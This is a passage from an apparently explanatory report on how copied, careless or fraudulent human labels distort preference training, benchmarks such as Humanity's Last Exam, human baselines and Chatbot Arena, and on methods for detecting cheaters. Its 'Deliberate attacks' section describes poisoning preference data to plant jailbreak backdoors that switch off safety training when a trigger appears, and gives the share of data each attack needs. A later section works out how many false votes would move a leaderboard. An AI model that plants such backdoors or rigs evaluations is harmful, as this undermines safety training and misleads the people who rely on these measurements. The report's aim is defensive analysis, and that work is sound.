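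Developers' open use of model labels offers some indirect evidence. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a language model to choose between pairs of answers and trained on its choices, which can produce a usable model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* recommends strong models for labelling maths and coding questions, where human annotators may lack the expertise.

In both projects, though, the developers chose the labelling model and wrote its instructions. A contributor might use a weaker chatbot, paste in only part of the conversation or leave out the guidelines. The developer also couldn't correct for the chatbot's known biases, such as a preference for its own outputs, without knowing which labels came from it.

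Labels copied from a chatbot may also have more influence than their number suggests, because a chatbot's preferences are more consistent than people's. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models to imitate human raters and randomly reversed some of their labels to mimic human inconsistency. Its results suggest that this inconsistency matters for reproducing how models learn from people. Without the reversals, a chatbot's labels would give training a more consistent signal, even where the chatbot is wrong.

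*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates such a bias with an artificial teacher whose scoring rule deviates from the true one by an adjustable amount. This resembles copying much more than random reversals do, because the teacher makes related mistakes on related comparisons. The teacher is still a simple scoring rule over 20 numerical features, whereas a real test would need a chatbot's labels on real text.

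The most useful experiment would replace 1%, 10% and 30% of human labels with choices that ordinary contributors got from their own chatbots, then ask new human raters to compare the trained models. The earlier comparison by Li and colleagues tested the extreme case, where one model makes all the choices, and the leakage score was 5.2%. If the effect is proportional to the amount of copying, a 10% rate would give a score of about 0.5%, too small for most evaluations to detect.

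### Deliberate attacks

Attackers can do more damage with fewer labels than careless contributors can, especially if they plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who wants the trigger to switch off a model's safety training. They tested the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

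Corrupting 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to damage the reward model. When the trigger was present, the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 73% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a normal test would have missed the problem. Getting the language model itself to misbehave took corrupting about 5% of the data. Corrupting 3% worked, though less effectively, when the attack covered a single topic or the training ran for longer.

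Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, ran similar attacks on three 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. Attacks that used a trigger and randomly chosen examples also had to poison 4% to 5% of the data. An attacker who could examine a trained model and pick the most influential examples had to poison only 0.5%. A contributor at a data vendor wouldn't normally have that access.

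| Attack | Model size | Share of data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 7 and 13 billion | 0.5% | Usually prefers the more harmful answer when the trigger is present |
| Rando and Tramèr, trained model | 7 and 13 billion | About 5% | Gives harmful answers when the trigger is present |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger, random examples | 7 billion | 4% to 5% | Gives harmful answers when the trigger is present |
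| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger, selected examples | 7 billion | 0.5% | Similar |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger, selected examples | 7 billion | About 25% | More harmful answers in general |

The difference between 0.5% and 25% probably arises because honest contributors never use the trigger, so the attacker supplies every label for prompts that contain it. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar prompts counteract the attacker's. The contractor who sometimes chose the worst outputs is in this weaker position, as is anyone who can only compare answers to other people's prompts.

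The same reasoning suggests that ordinary fraud could be a risk even when an operator's share of the whole dataset is tiny. If one operator supplies most of the labels in a rare language or a small specialist field, few honest labels there will contradict the fraudulent ones. None of these experiments tested that situation, though Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack is somewhat similar.

Controlling 5% of the labels is easier when the workforce is small. Two of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors would have supplied that share if they had average workloads. On HelpSteer3-Preference, which had 6,400 annotators, it would have taken about 320 accounts, and the other labels on each comparison could have outvoted theirs. Rando and Tramèr assumed one annotator per prompt and no quality checks, which makes their attack easier than it would be on a project like HelpSteer3-Preference.

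*RLHFPoison* (2023) tried to make a model write longer outputs, while *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tried to make it mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. The second attack worked on a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and using a smaller one, with 770 million, did not prevent it. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 attack that manipulated reward models by reversing only 0.3% of the labels, again on carefully selected examples.

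Newer results are mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), attackers corrupted 10% of the DPO preference pairs to make a model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The model learned to give the planted answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but this only partly changed what it wrote. DPO can satisfy a false label by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the planted one likely enough to appear.

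*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change a model that learns from users' votes. The changes included invented facts, false financial news and less secure code. This risk applies more to products that train directly on public feedback than to those that use labels from a vetted workforce.

Theory also allows a wide range of outcomes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that one strategic labeller can, in the worst case, ruin the result of an existing method for combining different people's preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes an analysis showing that an attacker who adds new pairs may need many of them. The results are compatible because the first concerns the worst case for a particular method and the second concerns a particular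 kind of attack, and neither predicts what a typical fraudster would do.

It is unclear how the percentages apply to the largest commercial models. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden harmful behaviour more easily than one with 1.5 billion. That study didn't involve corrupted preference labels, but it is a reason not to assume larger models are safer.

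### Training methods that allow for bad labels

Developers can also change the training method so that wrong labels do less harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a correction called Robust DPO. If L is the usual loss for a pair as labelled, L′ is the loss with the label reversed, and random errors reverse a share ε of all labels, the method minimises:

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

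On average, this gives the loss that correct labels would have produced. It has the same effect as replacing a recorded share q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns the 68% in the first example back into 80%. At ε = 50%, the denominator is zero and the correct share can't be recovered, because the labels are pure noise.

In the longer-answer example, the correction makes the estimate worse. Honest raters preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, and biased labels raised this to 52%. If the developer treats the 20% of false labels as random errors, the correction raises the share to 53%, further from the honest 40%. Correcting for random errors amplifies the majority preference, and the bias had already given the longer answer a majority.

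Robust DPO also requires a value for ε, and estimates vary. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* considers 5% to 20% enough for most real data, while *PORT* (2026) cites studies that put errors at 20% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF. If that were the rate of random errors spread evenly across the dataset, no model could match more than about 61% of the labels, but Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model matched 73% on the harmlessness part. Much of the noise in these estimates is probably real disagreement or depends on the particular item, as the *Optimal Transport* paper argues.

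Some methods don't require a known error rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses whose values for a label and its reverse always add up to the same total. Random errors then shrink the differences between good and bad reward models without changing which is best. The researchers prove that the resulting rewards rank answers in the right order. *PLC-DPO* (2026) deals with pairs where people have no real preference, whose labels other methods tend to treat as either correct or reversed.

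Methods for handling corrupted labels have produced modest practical gains so far. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared methods on a narrow task, scheduling calls by health workers. At the highest noise setting, the best version of its method earned a reward of about 500, compared with 400 for ordinary DPO. At the lower setting, ordinary DPO beat all three versions with a score of 729. Gao and colleagues found that discarding pairs with uncertain labels helped with some kinds of noise, but holding the model closer to its starting point didn't help.

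Most of these experiments use the easiest kind of corruption, random label reversals. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which reports tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, describes reversing the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs as a standard protocol. A method that passes this test can cope with careless clicking but may still learn the mistakes that recur when annotators copy a chatbot's answers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* goes further, with a method designed for an attacker who chooses a limited number of labels to reverse.

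Another approach, *RE-PO* (2025), estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those whose labels keep conflicting with what the model has learned from everyone else. On the MultiPref dataset, it rated most annotators as highly reliable and a small group as much less so. The weighting should help with annotators who click at random. But like the Dawid-Skene method, it could favour a coordinated group large enough to shape what the model learns, and mark down an honest expert who disagrees with the crowd.

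*BA-DPO* (2026) addresses bias more directly by estimating how strongly each annotator favours a feature such as length and correcting for it during training. This can work only if the dataset records who supplied each label, the developer knows which bias to look for, and there are enough labels from each person. HelpSteer3-Preference averages nineteen labels per person, which would be enough to identify someone who always picked the longer answer, but not someone who did so on a fifth of their tasks.

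## Audits of benchmarks, human baselines and public leaderboards

Auditors of a published benchmark start with only the finished questions and answers, unlike researchers who corrupt labels for an experiment and know which ones are false. Auditors can solve a question again and show that its key is wrong, but they can seldom show why. A wrong answer looks the same whether the contributor pasted it from a chatbot, wrote about a field they didn't know or made an ordinary mistake. A search for errors also misses copied answers that happen to be right.

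### How Humanity's Last Exam gathered its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data vendor Scale AI. The organisers collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors around the world, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

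The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The prize fund averaged about $38 for each question that reached human reviewers, which is poor pay if an expert spends an afternoon writing the question but decent pay if a chatbot produces it in a few minutes. Cheating was less attractive because the prizes went only to the best questions and contributors had to give their name and institution.

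Each submission went through three stages:

1. Several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried the question. If it had a short exact answer, it went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right.
2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees scored the question and suggested improvements.
3. The organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers chose the final set.

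Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, 6,000 of these became candidates for the final set.

The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to check the contributor's solution if that would take more than five. That is very little time to find a mistake in a fluent explanation, given that skilled non-specialists on GPQA spent over half an hour per question and still got most of them wrong. The instructions also told reviewers to mark a question "Unsure" if the submitter seemed suspicious. The organisers had evidently considered dishonest contributors, but the instruction doesn't show how many there were.

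### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, so the question is kept as a difficult one.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have wrong keys. The models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 95, and they "fail" all 50 faulty ones. Of the 145 questions that survive, about 34% have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted. If w is the share of submissions with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that models solve, then:

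share of survivors with wrong keys = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

| Submissions with wrong keys | Models solve 50% of sound questions | Models solve 90% | Models solve 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |

The share of faulty questions grows as models improve, because fewer sound questions remain. Human review can reduce that share. If reviewers removed half of the 50 faulty questions and none of the sound ones, 25 of the remaining 120 questions, or 21%, would be faulty.

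The filter concentrates some kinds of fraud in the same way. If 1% of contributors invented their answers, everyone else's were sound, and models solved 90% of the questions with sound answers, then 9% of the surviving questions would have invented answers. But HLE's filter also blocks the simplest kind of copying. If a contributor took an answer from o1, o1 would probably give the same answer in the test, and the filter would reject the question. A copied answer could get through if it came from a chatbot that wasn't used in the test, or if the model answered differently the second time, as models sometimes do.

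The filter therefore makes the kind of rank reversal in the earlier answer-key example less likely in HLE than in an unfiltered benchmark, at least where contributors copied from the models the organisers tested.

### What HLE's auditors found

Before releasing HLE, the organisers asked experts from leading American universities to check a sample of 300 questions. The organisers then removed or revised other questions with problems like those the experts found, and had a new sample of 300 checked. Contributors could reply to objections. From this process, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 20%.

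Wrong answer keys could have been much rarer among the original submissions. About 19% of attempts passed the model screening. If every faulty question passed, and reviewers removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an initial error rate of about 3% would produce the 15.4% figure. This estimate is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, and experts can disagree with a correct answer.

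In the first audit, the organisers treated a low acceptance rate for a contributor's submissions as one warning sign. This is the closest the audits come to evidence about the contributors themselves, but an honest beginner could have a low acceptance rate as easily as a spammer.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that applies AI to science, reported a higher rate for biology and chemistry. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, based on published literature. HLE's organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The counting rule could therefore explain about 7 of the 11 percentage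 points between the two results.

The organisers defend their stricter rule by saying that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They add that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. That is a fair reason not to call an answer wrong just because nobody can find it in the literature. But outside experts can't confirm such an answer either, and a contributor who made one up could also claim it came from their own experiments.

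### The 2026 re-verification

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions. The team was from the Chinese company Alibaba and included the group that develops its Qwen models. Outside experts assessed each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times to flag suspicious ones. If a question seemed repairable, two separate groups of experts proposed corrections and a third made the final decision.

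The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected explanations, which don't affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys. The paper's model scores can be used to estimate the share of questions where the team changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on all the text-only questions and 38.0 points on the changed ones. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models listed, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

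The 26% includes questions where the team corrected only the wording or notation, and it leaves out any wrong answer keys among the 689 uncertain questions, so even this figure isn't the share of wrong keys. The team mostly avoided repairing questions in engineering and the humanities, where it found correctness harder to establish.

| Model | All questions: original score | All questions: corrected score | Changed questions: original score | Changed questions: corrected score |
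|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every score by 8 to 12 points and separated two models that had tied, but otherwise left the ranking the same. They also changed some of the gaps between models, reducing Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9.

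If contributors had copied many wrong answers from a close relative of one of these models, that model should have done unusually well on the changed questions before the corrections. None did. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original answers most often, but they were also the strongest models on the whole test, and they may have seen some of the answers in training because the questions had been public for months. The lack of an outlier is weak evidence against large-scale copying from these model families, because the models all came out after the organisers had collected the questions.

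The corrections could also be biased. The team used models to find and repair errors, which might have shifted the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give, although experts had the final say. The team also had an interest in how Qwen performed, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most of the other models, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

Faulty questions had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. HLE measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is ideal. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's gap fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had apparently stated high confidence in many answers that the original key marked wrong.

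Wrong answer keys also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 15% of HLE's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score only about 85%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had learned the published keys.

### Errors without a known cause

Zhai and colleagues sort the defects they found into 19 types, with five for questions, ten for explanations and four for answers. The types describe what is wrong with the text but not how the mistake came about. "Incorrect answer" was the most common answer defect in all five subjects they analysed, making up 97% of such defects in biology and medicine. One explanation defect, "deceptive similarity", covers explanations that look plausible but contain subtle errors. A lot of chatbot writing would fit that description, but people write such explanations too.

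One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another checks it. The question was how often the checker would accept the draft if both models were identical. The original answer key gave less than 100% of the time, because different calculations on the hardware give slightly different results. In theory the answer is exactly 100%. Either a specialist used to real machines or a chatbot could easily make that mistake.

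In another case, the answer key placed the cause of a type of eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brain. The contributor may have confused two structures, known too little anatomy or copied the answer, and correcting the key does not show which happened.

Auditors could check for copying by comparing the wrong answer keys with the answers chatbots available at the time would have given. If one chatbot had made the same mistakes far more often than its rivals, copying would be a likely explanation. Drafts, editing histories or a contributor's other submissions would be more direct evidence. Zhai and colleagues worked from the questions, answers and explanations, which was enough to correct the test.

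Errors can be common in a benchmark even when no one alleges fraud. One example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The wiki systems-analysis.ru reports that 135 of the 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed.

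Epoch's notices don't attribute the errors to fraud, and the difficulty of the problems is enough to explain them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a thorough check is slow and expensive. FrontierMath's error rate was higher than most estimates for HLE, even though HLE took submissions from far more people and offered prizes. The comparison is loose because the auditors counted different things, but a high error rate is poor evidence of fraud.

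The FrontierMath corrections, like those to HLE, raised scores and left the rankings broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied. Both results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which scattered errors lower scores but seldom reverse a clear lead.

### Which way a contaminated human baseline moves

Chatbot use by participants can push a human baseline up or down, depending on whether the chatbot is better than they are. If participants would score h on their own, and a share c of their answers come from a chatbot that scores m, then:

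measured baseline = (1 − c)h + cm

The examples below assume that 20% of the answers come from a chatbot:

| People alone | Chatbot they use | Measured baseline | Model under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 66% | 90% | The model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 24 |
| 60% | 90% | 66% | 64% | The model wrongly appears to be behind |
| 80% | 60% | 76% | 78% | The model wrongly appears to be ahead |

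In the first row, participants use a chatbot as good as the model under test, so copying makes the claim that models beat people look weaker than it should and can't create a false one. Copying could create a false claim in the third row, where participants use a chatbot that is worse than they are. This was more likely a few years ago, and is more likely on specialist material that chatbots still handle badly.

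False expertise usually lowers the baseline. If 30% of the expert group on GPQA were non-specialists, the group would score about 56% instead of the specialists' 65%, and a model that scored 60% would seem to have beaten the experts. If those non-specialists pasted answers from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the group would instead score about 73%. The two kinds of fraud can therefore partly cancel out, so a plausible baseline may still contain fraud.

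*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* compared models with people on 200 pairs of research abstracts, each with one correct and one incorrect version. The models did better on average in all five areas of neuroscience. Most participants were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, and they reported their own expertise in each area. If some overstated their expertise, the human baseline could be lower than genuine specialists would score.

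The researchers also ranked the study's abstracts by how difficult they were for people and for each model. The average correlation between the human and model rankings was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. If most participants had pasted in answers from similar models, the rankings should have matched more closely. The low correlation makes widespread copying less likely, though a few participants could have copied without changing it much. Any copying from a chatbot that outperformed the participants would mean that the models' true lead over people was larger than the published one.

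Human baselines from supervised exams are much less open to doubt. *Large language models as data-driven engines for benchmarking preventive and clinical knowledge* compared models with 93 dental students who sat their final-year exams in China between 2023 and 2025. The students had two hours and no access to outside resources. They were all in the fifth year of the same programme, so the comparison did not depend on self-reported qualifications.

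This control limited the study to a narrow group of people. The participants were students from one dental school, not experienced dentists, and the models had no time limit and several attempts, so the paper warns against treating the scores as directly equivalent. An online study can recruit more experienced people, but it relies on them to follow the rules, and many of the Prolific workers in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment apparently didn't.

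Some published baselines are hard to trace to any participants. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper about improving models' scientific reasoning, says that human experts average over 90% on HLE, but HLE's own paper evaluates only models. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the audits, since experts who disagree with about 15% of the answers would be unlikely to match more than 90% of the key. Readers can't judge whether AI use affected a baseline like this without knowing who took the test and under what conditions.

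### How many votes can move a leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have no answer key to audit. Their visitors aren't paid for each vote, so someone who casts false votes probably wants a particular model to rise or fall.

The site hides the models' names while people vote, so a manipulator would have to recognise a model from its answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) studies how well such manipulation could work. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 honest comparisons, and a rival has a slightly higher win rate against similar opponents. Every false vote counts as a win for the first model:

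| Gap to the rival | False votes needed to draw level | Share of the model's votes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 204 | 2% |
| 2 points | 417 | 4% |
| 5 points | 1,111 | 10% |
| 10 points | 2,500 | 20% |

In these figures, the false votes don't change the rival's record and models are ranked by win rate alone, whereas a real leaderboard also adjusts for the strength of each opponent. The number of false votes needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. A new model with 1,000 comparisons could close a one-point gap in win rate with about 20 false votes, while an established model with 100,000 would need about 2,000.

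Random pairing makes manipulation slower. If a model appears in one comparison out of fifty, a manipulator would have to go through about 10,200 comparisons to cast 204 votes for it, which a program could do much more easily than a person. This calculation covers only votes in the promoted model's own comparisons. The vote-rigging paper also proposes a broader strategy, so 10,200 may not be the minimum number of comparisons an attack needs.

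Even with 10,000 honest comparisons, each model's win rate has a margin of error of about one point either way, so a one-point lead means little. A few hundred false votes could change which of two similar models ranks first, but the honest votes hadn't clearly established that order. Making a middling model look like a clear leader would take roughly as many false votes as the last two rows show.

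Random clicks do less harm, as in preference data. If 10% of visitors clicked at random, the ranking would stay the same on average, but the operators would need about 23% more votes to measure the gaps between models as precisely.

A shared bias can still change the ranking. Suppose 10% of visitors always choose the longer answer, and one model gives the longer answer in 60% of its comparisons. If it would otherwise win half its comparisons, its win rate rises to 51%, or to 55% if it always gives the longer answer. About 200 false votes in 10,000 would also raise it to 51%, but here nobody has tried to manipulate the ranking.

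## Tests of detection and prevention

Vendors and platforms can test contributors while the work is going on, unlike the auditors of a finished benchmark. Their checks cover both the labels and the people who submit them. Most published tests of these checks come from academic surveys and simulations, so the error rates may differ in paid labelling work.

### Gold questions

Gold questions, whose answers the platform already knows, work on people who cheat by answering carelessly, because the platform can remove anyone who gets too many wrong. They work less well on people who use a good chatbot, which answers gold questions as well as any others.

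Suppose a platform asks 20 two-choice gold questions and requires 16 correct answers. Someone who clicks at random passes 0.6% of the time. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time passes 63% of the time, and someone who pastes answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time passes 96% of the time. The test therefore rejects over a third of the honest workers but only 4% of the copiers. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would keep 91% of the honest workers but let nearly every copier through.

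*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* makes the same point about online studies in general. For two decades researchers treated careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data, but such answers are no longer a reliable sign.

Gold questions are even weaker for preference labels. Two honest people can disagree about most pairs, so the platform has to use pairs in which one answer is clearly better. A chatbot will usually choose correctly on those, so the platform can't use them to tell whether a person or a chatbot is judging the closer pairs.

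A platform could instead test contributors with questions that people answer correctly and popular chatbots get wrong. With ten such questions, a contributor who always copied would miss all ten, while an honest one with 80% accuracy would miss two on average. But someone who copied on 30% of tasks would miss about four, and roughly one honest contributor in eight would miss at least that many. These questions also get harder to find as models improve, and they work only against people whose chatbot makes the expected mistake.

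How a contributor answers can reveal more than whether the answer is right. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users gave distinctive responses to simple attention checks, and they recommend making some checks open-ended. This helps when contributors write their answers, but not when they only choose between two buttons.

### Scoring people against each other

Peer prediction doesn't need known answers, because it scores contributors by what their answers reveal about other people's answers. The simplest version counts how often two people agree. But if only 5% of comments are toxic, someone who always clicks "not toxic" will agree with others almost every time and score well.

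An older method, correlated agreement, scores two people by how often they agree on the same question, minus how often they give the same answer on different questions. Someone who always clicks the same button agrees with others equally often in both cases, and so scores zero. But two people who paste from the same chatbot agree far more often on the same question than on different ones, so this method rewards them too.

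The 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues is designed for this case. The requester, meaning whoever is buying the labels, asks a chatbot the same questions. The method then compares answers only across questions on which that chatbot gave the same answer:

score = P(two people agree on the same question) − P(they agree on different questions where the chatbot's answer was the same)

For example, suppose both answers to a two-choice question are equally likely, honest workers are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that copiers get exactly the same answers from it as the requester did.

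| Pair | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions | Agree on different questions with the same chatbot answer | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 68% | 50% | 56.5% | 11.5 points |
| Honest worker and copier | 68% | 50% | 68% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

If a fifth of workers copy the chatbot's answers, a copier agrees with a random colleague 74% of the time, while an honest worker does so 68% of the time. Scoring by plain agreement therefore ranks copiers higher. The score conditioned on the chatbot's answer gives copiers zero and honest workers about 9 points. Once the requester knows that answer, a copied label adds no information about what other workers will say, but an honest label still does because honest workers can notice the same chatbot errors.

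Zhang and colleagues found the problem with plain agreement in real preference data, where GPT-4's labels shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. After the researchers conditioned on a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the two experts' labels shared more information with each other than GPT-4's did with human labels.

### What the guarantee assumes

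Zhang and colleagues prove two versions of their guarantee. The stronger version covers any form of cheating, including blending an honest view with a chatbot's answer. It assumes that the requester's chatbot answers account for nearly everything that cheaters' answers share with each other and with the truth. This assumption generally failed when the researchers tested it on real labels and five language models. Even two sets of answers from the same model had more in common than a third set could explain.

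The weaker version covers people who do some tasks honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires only that the answers of two honest workers share more information, beyond what the chatbot supplies, than the answers of two copiers or of a copier and an honest worker. This condition generally held when the requester and the cheaters used the same model.

The one exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where two sets of its answers shared more with each other (0.256 on the researchers' measure) than two human raters' answers did (0.225). For the other four models, the human pairs scored higher, but only by 0.04 to 0.05. The margins are small partly because a chatbot doesn't answer identically every time, so the requester's copy of its answers doesn't fully match what the cheaters submitted. The method could still catch GPT-4 users if most other workers were honest. If copying became normal,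 GPT-4 users would mostly be compared with each other and could outscore honest workers.

### How well it found simulated cheaters

Nobody knew who had cheated in the original datasets, so Zhang and colleagues treated the existing labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers, each rated by four people from Prolific. Up to 20% of the workers became copiers, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the dataset's most common label.

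The results use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scores better than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task and the copiers' model | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
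| Preferences, GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Preferences, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The Dawid-Skene method, which weights raters by their estimated reliability, did better against the weaker models on preferences, probably because workers who used them stood out from the other raters. It did much worse against GPT-4. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 preference trials, its AUC was 0.41 or lower, so it tended to rate cheaters above honest workers. The conditioned score never failed that badly, which is an advantage for a buyer who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect.

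An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing workers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers cheat, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that flagged 5% of honest workers would flag 45 of them and about 43 cheaters, so about half of the flagged workers would be honest. The score would be more useful for choosing which work to check again.

Chatbot answers for half of the questions were enough to beat the unconditioned method in all but one combination of model and task. Zhang and colleagues also tested an adapted version on reviews of 500 conference papers. It did better than a simple similarity measure at separating human reviewers from simulated AI users, but they describe it as a preliminary step.

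### A different chatbot, or one that is usually right

Copiers can outscore honest workers if they use a chatbot the requester hasn't tried. In the earlier example, suppose their chatbot is also right 80% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes. A copier then scores 11.5 points when paired with an honest worker, the same as an honest worker would, and 43.5 points when paired with another copier. If a fifth of the crowd copies, copiers average about 18 points and honest workers 11.5.

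Real chatbots share many mistakes, so the requester's model would usually remove part of this advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several candidate models and keeping each worker's lowest score. This worked well when copiers chose at random between two models and the requester had tried both. The researchers didn't test it on workers who copied from a model the requester hadn't tried.

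They also argue that the problem is smaller if every cheater uses a different model, because the answers then have less in common and older methods can identify the cheaters as outliers. That was more plausible with the five models they tested than it is now, because the newer models in Kohli's panel made correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

The score also shrinks as the chatbot improves. In the two-choice example, if the chatbot is right with probability m and honest workers are right with probability a, two honest workers score:

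2m(1 − m)(2a − 1)²

Honest workers who are right 80% of the time score 11.5 points when the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, 3.4 points when it is right 95% of the time and 0.7 points when it is right 99% of the time. Their scores fall, although their accuracy hasn't changed, because they have fewer chances to show that they know something the chatbot doesn't. This makes them hard to distinguish from a copier, who scores zero. An honest worker whose answers happen to match the chatbot's is also hard to distinguish from a copier.

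The score's precision depends on how many labels each worker provides. If the method used each question once, the standard error would be about 5 points for a worker with 180 labels, the average in the preference dataset. It would be about 16 points for a worker with 19 labels, the average in HelpSteer3-Preference, which is larger than any difference the method is meant to detect. The score therefore works best for subjective tasks where people still know something a chatbot doesn't and each contributor does a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models greatly outperform people, the method could reward mistakes that people share.

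### Accounts that answer alike

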